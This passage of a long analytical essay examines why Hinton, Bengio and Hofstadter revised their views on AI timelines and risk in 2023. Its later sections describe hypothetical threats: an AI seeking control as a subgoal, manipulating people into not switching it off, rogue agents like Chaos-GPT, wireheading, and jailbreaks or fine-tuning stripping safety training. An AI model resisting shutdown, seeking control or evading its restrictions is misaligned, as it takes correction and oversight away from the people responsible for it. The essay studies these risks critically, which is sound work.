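Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers have not found an analogue learning method that scales as well as backpropagation, but brains presumably use one that works very well, and nobody knows what it is. The failure to find it is therefore better evidence of the limits of current research than of the limits of brains. Hinton is also only fairly confident that the brain doesn't use backpropagation, and at EmTech he said "probably not".

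### How digital copies share what they learn

Suppose two copies of a network both have a certain weight set at 0.500. One copy processes medical papers, and the training software calculates that the weight should rise by 0.020. The other processes court judgments, and the software calculates that the weight should fall by 0.010. The software averages the two changes and raises the weight by 0.005, to 0.505, in both copies. After it has done the same for all the other weights, the copies are identical again, and both have learned from the medical papers and the judgments.

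Hinton usually talked about 10,000 copies of a model, which together could get through 10,000 times as much data as one. People can't copy what they learn to each other. He told the EmTech audience that if he learned a lot of quantum mechanics, he could not copy his weights into anyone else's brain and would have to explain it all.

This advantage of digital copies seems to have mattered a great deal to him. In *Geoffrey Hinton: It's far too late to stop artificial intelligence*, a New Yorker podcast from November 2023, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He said he had become worried because digital intelligences might already be as good as people and were much better at sharing knowledge with one another.

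Some arithmetic shows how big the difference could be. Take a network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Linguists have estimated that speech in many different languages carries about 39 bits of information a second. Reading out the whole network at that rate would take:

10^12 weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 39 bits a second ≈ 4.1 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,000 years

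Computers could transfer the same file in minutes or hours, depending on the connection. Hinton's own figures are rougher. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future*, a summary of one of his later talks, he compared about 100 bits in a spoken sentence with a billion bits in an exchange between two digital systems, a factor of ten million. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he puts the exchange at about a trillion bits for a network with a trillion connections.

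But the 16 bits per weight measure storage space, not how much the network has learned. Before training, the weights are random numbers that hold no knowledge, yet they take up the same 1.6 × 10^13 bits as the finished ones.

Hinton helped show that much of a large network's storage can be unnecessary by developing distillation, a technique that trains a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learns from the probabilities the large one gives to all the possible answers, not only from the correct answer. He compared this to an art teacher who tells the class that a painting is a Titian, but an odd one that looks a bit like a Raphael. If a small network can learn most of what a large one has learned, the large one did not need all its bits to store it.

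The figure for speech, by contrast, understates how much a listener can learn from a sentence, because the listener already knows a lot. "The bridge is closed" carries few bits and takes a second or two to say, but somebody who knows the town can use it to work out a new route, warn a friend and guess that the shops across the river will be quiet.

So 13,000 years is how long it would take to dictate the numbers, not to teach somebody what the model knows. The advantage is probably still very large, because even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, dictating the useful bits would take 13 years without a break.

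More importantly, in 2023 this sharing happened during training, not between the chatbots the public was using. Companies trained a model and then released it with its weights fixed, so a copy helping a doctor in Toronto passed nothing on to a copy helping a lawyer in London. Rothman notes that a brain, by contrast, can learn continuously. Averaging is also the normal way to spread a large training run over thousands of chips, so it had already contributed to GPT-4's performance, and treating it as a further advantage would count it twice. It would become a further advantage if companies let released copies keep learning and pooled the results. Nothing about digital hardware prevents this, although copies that learn separately for a long time may become too different for simple averaging to work.

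Hinton acknowledged that analogue computation also has advantages. A brain needs so little energy that the world can support billions of them, all different. Ten thousand identical copies of a digital model may also share the same blind spots.

### A trillion connections against a hundred trillion

Hinton also told the EmTech audience that large language models have about a trillion connections and people have about a hundred trillion, yet GPT-4 probably has a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. On those figures, it has 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. He concluded that backpropagation "may be a much, much better learning algorithm than what we've got", which he called "scary".

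Hinton told the Guardian that he had spent 50 years trying to make computer models learn a bit as the brain does, and that he had realised only "very recently" that the big models were "actually much better than the brain" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

All three numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. In 2016, Hinton had estimated that the brain has a thousand trillion weights, not a hundred trillion. Nobody has a unit for measuring how much a person knows, so "a thousand times" is an impression. But the argument could still hold if all three numbers were off by a lot, because a factor of 100,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

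A more serious problem with comparing GPT-4 and the brain on general knowledge is that the comparison includes all the brain's connections but only some of what they do. These connections store facts of the kind GPT-4 can recite, but they also let people see, balance, catch a ball, recognise a friend's walk and remember their own lives.

Knowing a lot is also different from learning well. An encyclopaedia contains more facts than any person knows, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. In reply, Hinton asked his audience to imagine one doctor who has seen a thousand patients and another who has seen a hundred million. The second doctor, if not too forgetful, will have seen rare diseases many times and noticed patterns that a thousand patients could never reveal. This is a good explanation of how broad knowledge could lead to insight, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had found such patterns.

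Language models also need far more data than children do. Children encounter about a hundred million words by their early teens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, roughly three thousand times as many. Yann LeCun told Rothman that there is a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving car companies have needed hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training. In 2016, Hinton himself had taken the need for so much data as a sign that better methods were still to be found.

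The comparison with a child may understate how well language models learn, because evolution has shaped a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. Once trained, a model can sometimes pick up a new task from a handful of examples, as GPT-3 did. But it draws on long training in text, just as a teenager learning to drive draws on 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. Training on text doesn't help with parking a car, so this defense of the models is much stronger for language than for physical skills.

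People who disagree about whether backpropagation learns better than the brain may mean different things by "better". When the EmTech interviewer asked Hinton what he meant, he said that backpropagation can pack more information into a few connections. By that standard it probably beats the brain. If "better" means learning more from each example, the brain is still far ahead. The two may have solved different problems, since a brain has many connections and little experience, while a language model has relatively few connections and a lot of training data. Someone who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to learn and a hundred trillion connections, or some 40,000 connections for every second of life.

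Which learning method is more elegant may not matter much to the question of danger, because a method that uses data inefficiently can still produce a very capable system if its owner has enough data. But Hinton sometimes drew too broad a conclusion from his claim about connections. It shows that a digital network can store a remarkable amount in a small space. It does not establish whether such a network can learn things for which there are few examples, including most things that nobody has discovered yet.

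### Jokes, paint and understanding

Hinton had told Robinson that it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. In 2023, he tested ChatGPT with his own joke, "Fox News is an oxy moron", which he had come up with as a reply to an interview request from Fox News. ChatGPT first explained that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton then drew attention to the space before "moron", and was astonished when ChatGPT gave a second explanation, that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

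The example is impressive because Hinton had just invented the joke, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have copied an explanation from its training text. ChatGPT did need a hint. But Hinton had said years earlier that computers would find jokes hard, so he did not choose the test to fit the result.

Hinton gave GPT-4 a puzzle about painting a house. Some of the rooms are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 suggested painting the blue rooms yellow. Hinton pointed out that this works, though it is not the natural solution (most people would use white paint). To find it, a system has to combine the fact that yellow paint fades within a year with the two-year deadline. Researchers had found it very hard to program such common sense by hand.

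Hinton thought people were still better than GPT-4 at reasoning, and he put its IQ at around 80 or 90. But a friend of his had compared the situation to one in which genetic engineers have raised the IQ of grizzly bears to 65, taught them English, and now hope to reach an IQ of 210.

One joke and one puzzle, both chosen by Hinton, are not a systematic test, and a researcher who tries many questions will naturally remember the ones with surprising answers. Hinton also gave Rothman a more general argument when discussing people who call these systems "glorified autocomplete". He said that you have to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word, so training a network to predict well forces it to understand.

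If the last sentence of a detective story begins "The murderer was", a system that can reliably supply the next word has to keep track of the clues. So perfect prediction seems to require something like understanding. But no real model predicts perfectly. A model may reach a good score through a mixture of real understanding and shortcuts, and one can't tell from the score alone how much of each there is. Hinton's argument shows that prediction can lead to understanding, but one has to look at how the models behave to see how far they have got.

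Sceptics also object that people learn from experience, while a language model only processes text about a world it doesn't live in. Hinton answered with an analogy to a dead dragonfly he kept in a cupboard. He said the larva had turned into a kind of soup, from which the adult insect had formed. (This is closer to what happens to a caterpillar in its chrysalis, which he also mentioned. A dragonfly larva becomes an adult without dissolving.) He thought training similarly breaks human writing down and builds something new from it. The analogy only restates his view that the result is different in kind from the ingredients.

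The models' mistakes did not trouble Hinton much. He preferred to say that chatbots "confabulate", the psychologists' word for making up answers, rather than "hallucinate", because people do it too. He gave the example of John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who described White House conversations without knowing that Nixon had taped them. Dean got many details wrong, including who had said what, but was right about the gist. Hinton may be right about how memory works, but made-up answers are still a problem for readers who need correct references.

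Some people thought he was speaking outside his field. Melanie Mitchell wrote on Twitter that it might be better to ask cognitive scientists when machines would become smarter than people. "I am a cognitive scientist," Hinton replied. This was fair, since his first degree was in experimental psychology, but his reply included no argument to persuade the cognitive scientists who disagreed with him. In Cambridge he said, "I don't think there is anything special about people, other than to other people." Anyone who shares that view will need less evidence to believe that a machine understands.

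The dispute about the word "understand" has only a limited bearing on the danger. A system that can make workable plans and write persuasive messages could do harm whether or not a philosopher would agree that it understands them. The danger depends more on how widely and reliably it can do these things, and GPT-4's record on that was mixed in 2023.

### Why a more intelligent system might seek control

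The final part of Hinton's argument is close to Stuart Russell's point about the coffee robot. A useful system has to be able to set its own subgoals. If you ask an assistant to get you to a meeting in another city, you don't want to have to tell it to look up the trains. But Hinton told Rothman that one subgoal, "get more control", helps with almost all goals. He noted at EmTech that people had already built a version of ChatGPT that calls ChatGPT, which was a step towards systems that set their own subgoals. If such systems got carried away with gaining control, he said, "we're in trouble".

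LeCun gave Rothman the same objection he had made in 2019, and said that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone", not intelligence. Hinton accepted much of this. He said that evolution had given people goals they can't turn off, such as avoiding pain and eating enough, and that digital systems have no such goals because they did not evolve. If people could give them the right goals, he said, "maybe it'll all be okay". Hinton's worry, like Russell's, does not depend on a drive to dominate.

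An intelligent system will not necessarily pursue control. An assistant asked to book a train ticket could always find a seat if it ran the railway, but taking over a railway is a slow and risky way to get one, and a system trained to finish small jobs in a few steps has no reason to try. The danger is greater when the goal is large and open-ended, when the system can act for a long time unchecked, and when its training has rewarded results with little regard for how it achieved them. Hinton did not set out these conditions in 2023, nor did he point to a system that had tried to gain control over people.

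Hinton's case rested more on what researchers did not yet know. He said the research question was how to stop such systems from ever wanting control, "and nobody knows the answer". LeCun expected it to be "relatively easy" to design systems whose objectives match people's. Neither man could settle the matter by experiment, because the systems they were arguing about did not exist. Hinton thought this uncertainty was a reason to start work. That argument is persuasive if the systems might arrive within 20 years, but the work would have been much less urgent on the timeline he held in 2015.

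He also repeated his old observation that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. This deserves some weight, but not much, because nearly all the examples are animals, which evolved separately and had no part in designing one another. People choose an AI's training data and can test the system before they release it. But they can't read a network's goals from its weights, so they have less control over its design than this suggests.

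Hinton argued that a dangerous AI system might talk people out of switching it off. A language model learns from every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote, he said, so a much more intelligent one would be very good at manipulation. People would be like a two-year-old whose parents ask whether he wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise that he could refuse both. When Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that most AI researchers thought the end of civilisation was "baloney", Hinton asked how he planned to make sure that a much smarter machine did not manipulate people into giving it control.

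An AI system's ability to persuade has limits, because it needs someone who will listen, and people can refuse to act on what it tells them or have others check it first. An operator could also restrict whom a dangerous system talks to. But the operator would have to choose to do this, and in 2023 companies were competing to give as many people as possible access to their most capable models.

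## Why did Yoshua Bengio change his mind?

Bengio, like Hinton, forecast human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, but for different reasons. Hinton had come to think that the existing training method might already be better than the brain's. Bengio still believed in 2023 that language models lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning he calls System 2, but the gap had become much smaller than he expected, and he was working on a way to close it. He then realised that most of his reasons for not worrying about AI had depended on human-level AI being far away.

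### Looking for ChatGPT's failures

Bengio recalled in his August 2023 essay that when ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures. He found that it produced incoherent text in unusual cases, which suggested to him that it was still a long way from System 2 reasoning. This fit what he had told Ford in 2018, when he doubted that a computer could get far with language just by reading.

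Within a month or two he had grown increasingly impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test, at some statistical threshold", which he had not expected at all. He cited no experiment for this, so it is best read as a specialist's impression. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but in most cases it could at least produce "the appearance of reasoning".

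GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and Bengio thought it had clearly made progress on System 2. OpenAI had not published the details, but he thought it had probably kept the same basic design and just used more computing power, longer training and more or better data. If so, this was awkward for him, because he had argued in his own papers that System 2 needed ingredients these networks lacked.

He signed the pause letter at the end of that month. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that AI was accelerating unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* quotes him as adding, "my opinion on these topics has changed". He wrote this months before the August essay, so the claim that he changed his mind in early 2023 does not rest only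 on his later memory.

### The missing piece

Bengio says in the essay that he had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that could bridge the System 2 gap. He does not name it, but it is almost certainly the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Mila's *GFlowNets* traces the method to *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, a 2021 paper by Emmanuel Bengio that Yoshua Bengio co-authored. The hosts of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk wrote in *#063* (2022) that he believed GFlowNets "hold the key to unlocking machine abstract reasoning itself".

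A GFlowNet builds an answer step by step, and learns to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to its score:

P(x) = R(x) / Z

Here x is an answer, R(x) is its score and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible answers. Suppose a doctor is considering three diagnoses, with scores of 6, 3 and 1 based on the evidence. Z is then 10, so the network should propose the diagnoses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system trained only to get the highest score would propose the same diagnosis every time.

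This is easy to do by hand for three diagnoses, but there are far too many possible molecules or scientific theories for a computer to list them all and add up their scores. Older methods move from one candidate to similar ones and tend to get stuck near the first good group they find. Bengio wrote in *Generative Flow Networks* that he used to think this problem was intractable. System 2 is relevant because careful reasoning often means keeping several explanations in mind and giving each roughly the weight it deserves.

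Bengio had not decided that bigger models alone would be enough. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a post from eight days before he signed the pause letter, acknowledged that scaling "seems to work really well". But they also pointed out that large systems still made significant factual errors and did not think as people do. (Edward Hu was his doctoral student.)

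His forecast therefore depended partly on research that had not yet succeeded, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own methods. But the forecast could come true even if GFlowNets failed, because several groups were trying to fix the same shortcomings, and after ChatGPT they had billions of dollars to spend on it.

### From centuries to 5 to 20 years

The essay gives his old estimate for human-level AI as "decades to centuries" and his new one as 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043) with 90% confidence. In June 2023 Bengio had given slightly different figures in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he answers a list of objections. His old estimate there was 20 to 100 years. His new one was also 5 to 20 years, but with 95% confidence and for "superhuman" AI, which outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. In 2018 he had told Ford that it was useless to guess a date.

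Bengio had adopted Hinton's argument about the advantages of digital hardware, so he expected a machine that could learn as well as a person to overtake people more or less automatically. This makes the switch between human-level and superhuman AI less important than it might seem.

His confidence is harder to defend. A 95% chance of 5 to 20 years leaves at most 5% for anything later than 2043, including never. Yet in the same FAQ he wrote that superhuman AI "could still be decades in the future", and that he hoped so. He also raised the objection that researchers who reach the top of one mountain often find another behind it, much as he had told Ford, and began his answer with "Very true". Someone who takes unseen obstacles seriously should probably allow more time for them. His old and new ranges overlap only at 20 years, so by his own account his earlier estimate was badly wrong, which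 is normally a reason to give a wider range the next time.

None of this is evidence against the near end of the range. Bengio's argument for acting depended only on there being a real chance of human-level AI within a decade or so, and the evidence for that was much better than the evidence for the 90% figure.

### Why the shorter timeline frightened him

A shorter timeline does not necessarily make a researcher afraid. Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that LeCun had also revised his estimates (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*), yet LeCun was not afraid.

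Nearly all of Bengio's reasons for calm had depended on human-level AI being far off. He had assumed that society would enjoy many benefits from AI well before then. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He also expected human-level AI to use quite different methods from current systems, so designing safety measures for it seemed premature. If human-level AI was likely to be a descendant of GPT-4 and might arrive in five years, he could no longer rely on any of these reasons.

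He also noticed how easily people could turn a harmless model into a harmful one. One way is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. Bengio wrote that this took very little data and cost almost nothing. The model has already learned about chemistry, software and human weaknesses from its main training, so fine-tuning only has to change how it uses that knowledge. Companies make their models polite and cautious with a fairly short phase of training, and another short phase can undo it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service, but a cleverly worded prompt may work without either. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found prompts that got round its restrictions.

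Another simple change turns a chatbot into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions. In spring 2023 a program called Auto-GPT did this with OpenAI's models. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model to break it into steps, carried out steps such as searching the web, then gave the model the results and prompted it for the next step. Somebody set up a version called Chaos-GPT as a joke and told it to destroy humanity. It was nowhere near capable of this, but Bengio asked what such a program might manage in 5 or 10 years.

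He then read more about AI safety and reached what he called a "critically important conclusion", that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had taken the possibility of an uncontrollable agent seriously in the 2019 debate with LeCun, but in 2023 he thought researchers, himself included, might build one before anyone had solved the problem.

### Rogue AI, step by step

Bengio tried to set the danger out formally in May 2023. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large part of humanity. He calls a system autonomous and goal-directed if it sets goals and tries to achieve them, even if these are only subgoals of something a person asked for. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

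1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
3. Developers already train systems to pursue goals, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. So they could also build a superintelligent system that pursues goals.
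4. Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming people.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee this. So as soon as people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could build a potentially rogue AI.

Anyone who accepts that brains are machines will find it hard to reject the whole argument, but its conclusion is modest. Bengio admits that step 4 follows more or less from his definitions, and step 5 only establishes that somebody could build a system that could do terrible harm. He raises this objection himself and answers it by describing how a dangerous system might come about.

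The simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone to build one on purpose. Murderous people have always existed, but very few have had the means to kill millions. A nuclear weapon requires huge capital and expertise, whereas anybody with a computer can download software. Bengio thought that if the recipe for a rogue AI became public, one or a few genocidal people would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

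People might also build a dangerous AI by accident. A military AI with orders to destroy an enemy's computer networks might treat the people who run those networks as obstacles. Armies and companies would have a reason to give their systems more freedom to act, because a system that has to wait for human approval is slower than a rival that doesn't.

Bengio was also worried about "wireheading". The name comes from experiments in which an animal with an electrode in its brain learns to press a lever for pleasure, and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger or thirst. An AI that found a way to give itself rewards might similarly abandon its task. It would have reason to harm people only if it planned ahead and identified them as a threat to its future rewards.

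Bengio compares badly aligned AI to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but that is hard to specify, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine because that is cheaper, or lobby to change the law. The comparison shows how a system can follow its instructions and still do damage. It also gives some grounds for optimism, because people have lived with corporations for centuries and have often corrected them. Bengio would reply that a corporation is made up of people, who can refuse to take part or report what it is doing, and that it is not much cleverer than the government that regulates it.

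### The objections he put to himself

Bengio wrote the FAQ in June because, he said, he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He eventually included 23 questions from a sceptic and answered all of them. He had once held some of the sceptic's views.

One argument was that it is pointless to regulate superhuman AI before anyone knows what it will look like, just as nobody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. "I used to think exactly like this," Bengio replied. He now thought that a technology with over 100 million users was well past that stage. He argued that licences, audits and tests of what a model can do don't depend on its exact design, and that governments are so slow that they have to start early. This answer works well for GPT-4 and similar models, but rules written for them might not fit a later system that works differently.

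Another objection came from LeCun, who told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that human-level AI will not just emerge. He said people will have to build it deliberately, and they won't if they can't make it safe. Bengio answered that people can be greedy or malicious, and can also be honestly mistaken about whether something is safe. He gave the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

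The sceptic also suggests that a superhuman AI would be intelligent enough to understand what people want. Bengio agrees that it might be, but points out that it would not necessarily do what they want. A con artist, for example, can understand his victim's wishes and still cheat him. Bengio also notes that when people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they reward it for pleasing and convincing them, which is not the same as telling the truth.

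Perhaps the best objection in the FAQ is that if most advanced AI systems are safe, they could help people catch or outcompete the few that are not. LeCun had argued something similar in 2019. Bengio accepts that this could help, but says it requires safe systems to exist already. His main fear was that somebody would discover an improved algorithm, apply it at the scale companies already use, and end up with a system far more intelligent than any other, leaving nothing of similar ability to defend against it. So the disagreement depends largely on whether progress comes in big jumps or small steps. GPT-4 is ambiguous evidence on this. Its abilities surprised people, but as far as Bengio could tell they came from more of the same method, in which case a competitor with enough money could probably catch up.

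He took the political objections seriously too. He agreed that fear of extinction could be an excuse for mass surveillance, which he opposed. He also agreed that keeping the most powerful models out of public hands would slow open research, but he was prepared to accept that. Some people thought worrying about extinction was a distraction from the discrimination that AI already causes. He replied that nobody ignores future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts.

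### How likely is a catastrophe?

A forecast of when AI will reach human level says little about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Bengio's FAQ includes a poll that makes this easy to see. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that governments do nothing new:

- A: within 10 years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic.
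- C: if A happens, somebody makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences are enough to protect people.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Someone who agrees about the timeline but gives B and C only a 10% chance each, and is 95% confident in the defences, gets 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. The two expect superhuman AI equally soon, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

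Bengio's figure was near the high end. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in 2023 as giving "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Experience with neural networks helps with A, but much less with B, which concerns human malice, or D, which concerns things like computer security and public health. Bengio himself says the poll requires expertise in several fields.

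The formula also treats B and C as independent, although a society that is careless about one will probably be careless about the other. Bengio adds that cutting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much, which is true only if the risk is already small. Suppose that a million people have access and 1 in 10,000 of them would attempt mass murder. An attempt is then practically certain. If only a thousand people have access, the chance of at least one attempt is still about 10%, so the restriction reduces the risk greatly, but only by a factor of about 10.

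### Was the danger compatible with how people build AI?

In 2018 Bengio had dismissed stories about superintelligent machines, partly because they did not fit how researchers were building AI. Faster progress does not answer that objection, because if a program that predicts text has no goals, it will still have none if it is built 30 years earlier than expected.

Bengio also answers in the FAQ that systems with goals already exist, because reinforcement learning trains systems to pursue them. But this was already true in 2018, when programs trained this way had beaten the best human players at Go, so it can't be the whole reason he changed his mind.

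Auto-GPT combined a goal with broad knowledge of the world, which was new in 2023, and it did so with a modest amount of ordinary code. The Go programs had a goal but no knowledge of the world outside the board, while language models had broad knowledge but, as Bengio wrote in May, "little or no agency". Auto-GPT performed badly, but after it appeared, it was difficult to maintain that the way people built AI ruled out dangerous agents.

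Bengio had much less evidence that dangerous agents were likely. He wrote that subgoals seemed to emerge inside GPT-4, but he gave no example. He could also appeal to the argument that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, but he had known that argument since at least 2019. By mid-2023, he had shown that his old objection was no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger, but he had not shown that a capable agent would turn against people.

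His preferred solution is also partly consistent with his former view. He was quite confident that people could build superhuman AI that only answered questions and had no goals of its own, an idea he later pursued at LawZero, a non-profit. The danger would then depend on what people chose to build. But he thought somebody could easily turn a safe question-answering system into an agent by adding a program like Auto-GPT, so he wanted laws and treaties as well as better designs.

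### Why he had looked away

Bengio later thought he had failed to act on the argument of Russell's *Human Compatible* partly for psychological reasons. He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it is painful for them to think they may have contributed to something terribly destructive. So they push the thought aside or find a comforting argument. He had continued to feel good about his research while "somehow looking the other way".

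Bengio wrote that he could not rationally reject the possibility of a catastrophe, or ignore what he felt for his 20-month-old grandson and everyone else it might harm. Some days he wished he could brush these thoughts away and be as he was before 2023.

This account is believable but incomplete. Professional forecasters with no career in AI to protect also underestimated how fast language models would improve, so he didn't need a flattering self-image to think that human-level AI was a long way off. Self-image better explains why he agreed in 2019 that the danger was real and then went back to work on System 2.

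Using this kind of explanation against other people is also risky. A critic could just as easily say that a famous scientist enjoys the attention a warning brings, and neither explanation shows whether the danger is real. Bengio seems to have been aware of this. He wrote that his own thinking was probably still biased, and asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

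Bengio compared the dispute among researchers to a problem in machine learning. Several models can fit the same data equally well but give very different predictions for cases the data do not cover, so it is better to average over all of them than to trust one completely. He thought people should likewise give some weight to every view consistent with the facts, and neither announce certain doom nor ridicule other people's fears as "science fiction", a phrase he had used himself in speaking to Ford five years before.

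Bengio began the essay by complaining about a BBC headline from 31 May that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, reported on the same interview for Fortune that day and quoted him as saying, "You could say I feel lost." In both versions, he says the situation is emotionally challenging for people inside the field. In his own version, he then talked about people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around the idea of doing something useful for humanity.

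The two accounts can't both be right about the word "lost", but the difference matters little because in late August he used much stronger language, telling TIME that it was like finding out "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". His complaint about the phrase "life's work" was better founded. He was asking whether the current direction of his work, racing to close the gap between AI and human intelligence, was consistent with his values, not renouncing everything he had done since 1986.

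### Szilard, Fermi and two kinds of caution

Nobody can run an experiment on machines more intelligent than people, so Bengio had to decide what to do without the sort of evidence he was used to. He turned to a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. According to Szilard, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

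Bengio thinks a scientist should not claim more than the evidence supports, so Fermi was right not to announce that a chain reaction was coming. But he thinks someone who has to make a decision should often prepare for things that will probably not happen, as people do when they insure a house. In the FAQ he also distinguishes unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones. If a scenario is broadly plausible but nobody knows the details, he thinks people should try to find them out before dismissing it.

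This principle is sound, so a critic who shows only that a catastrophe is unproven has not answered him. But the story of Szilard and Fermi is persuasive partly because everyone knows that it ended with Fermi himself producing the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942, whereas people tend to forget the 10% risks that came to nothing.

It can also be hard to tell which action is the cautious one. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret, but he also helped persuade the American government to take up the research that eventually produced an atomic bomb, because he feared Germany would build one first. People who agree with Bengio about the danger of AI could similarly conclude that they should build it before someone worse does.

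Bengio wanted governments to ban autonomous AI agents more capable than GPT-4, and he told TIME that he intended to move his own research towards safety. He later said on the podcast ACM ByteCast that he had spent most of his career trying to understand the gap between deep learning and human intelligence. He said he was still studying that gap, but now to understand what could go wrong.

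## Which other senior researchers changed their minds, and which did not?

Hofstadter is the only other senior figure whose change of mind is documented about as well as Hinton's and Bengio's. Several researchers signed a letter in 2023 but have no documented change of mind, either because they had already been worried for years or because their earlier views are unclear. LeCun, Andrew Ng and others saw the same models and were not alarmed. Surveys of ordinary researchers show that their timelines shifted a lot that year, but their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe hardly changed.

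### Hofstadter in June 2023

Hofstadter's old estimate dated from about 1960, when he was learning how computers worked. A typing error could ruin a whole program, and a working program did only what its author had literally written. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of Amy Jo Kim's podcast, he told her that he had come to see AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He thought this would take hundreds of years. Even after that long, he expected machines to approach the human mind "from beneath" without overtaking it, so he wasn't worried. He remembered his views this way in 2023, although he had told Google's engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him.

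Programs that could play chess and Go, translate, and finally write poetry gradually weakened this belief. His new answer, 5 years or 20 or no idea, described his state of mind more than it forecast a date, but both numbers are far less than hundreds of years.

Hofstadter had argued for decades, most fully in his book *I Am a Strange Loop*, that a self arises when a system's activity loops back on itself. In a language model, signals travel only from the first layer of the network to the last. He told Kim he would never have thought that anything deep could come out of such a network. He concluded that he had been naive, and that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had imagined.

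Hofstadter may have conceded too much, because ChatGPT is weaker evidence against his theory than he thought. Signals go one way through the network while the model chooses a word fragment, but the software then adds that fragment to the text and runs the whole network again. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an answer of 500 fragments involves 48,000 layers of computation, with each fragment influencing all the later ones. This is a loop of a sort, like long division on paper, where each line you write becomes the input to the next step, though it is narrow compared with the loops in a brain.

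He also changed his mind about whether the machines' words mean anything. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that strung random words together in grammatical patterns, and he wondered how it differed from him. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world over a long time, which his program's words didn't do. He thought ChatGPT's words now did so "a great deal", and that he therefore had to start assigning meaning to them. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, and that ideas imply thinking and some degree of consciousness.

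Hofstadter called this a slippery slope, and each step is open to question. A weather station's readings track the weather reliably, but hardly anybody thinks the station has ideas. He also knew that ChatGPT's words sometimes did not track things at all. He had seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false because n = 1 gives 4.

He was frightened by the prospect of machines overtaking people and by how fast it was happening. He thought it might be all right for people to hand over to more intelligent successors over hundreds of years, but not within a few years. He feared that humanity would soon be "eclipsed" by something as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He was unsure whether the machines would also destroy us, but found it "certainly conceivable". When Kim asked what had terrified clever people in a similar way in the past, he said "Fire",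 and added that we might already have set the forest alight.

Hofstadter counts as a convert on timing, since he gave his old and new estimates and explained the change. The case is weaker on catastrophic risk. Unlike Bengio, he did not describe how a machine would come to harm people, and most of what he dreaded would happen even if the machines were perfectly kind. He also mentioned the interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, so his alarm may owe something to Hinton's. His testimony is most valuable because he had long before published a detailed theory of what thinking requires, and the new models did things that the theory had led him not to expect.

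### Signing without a documented change

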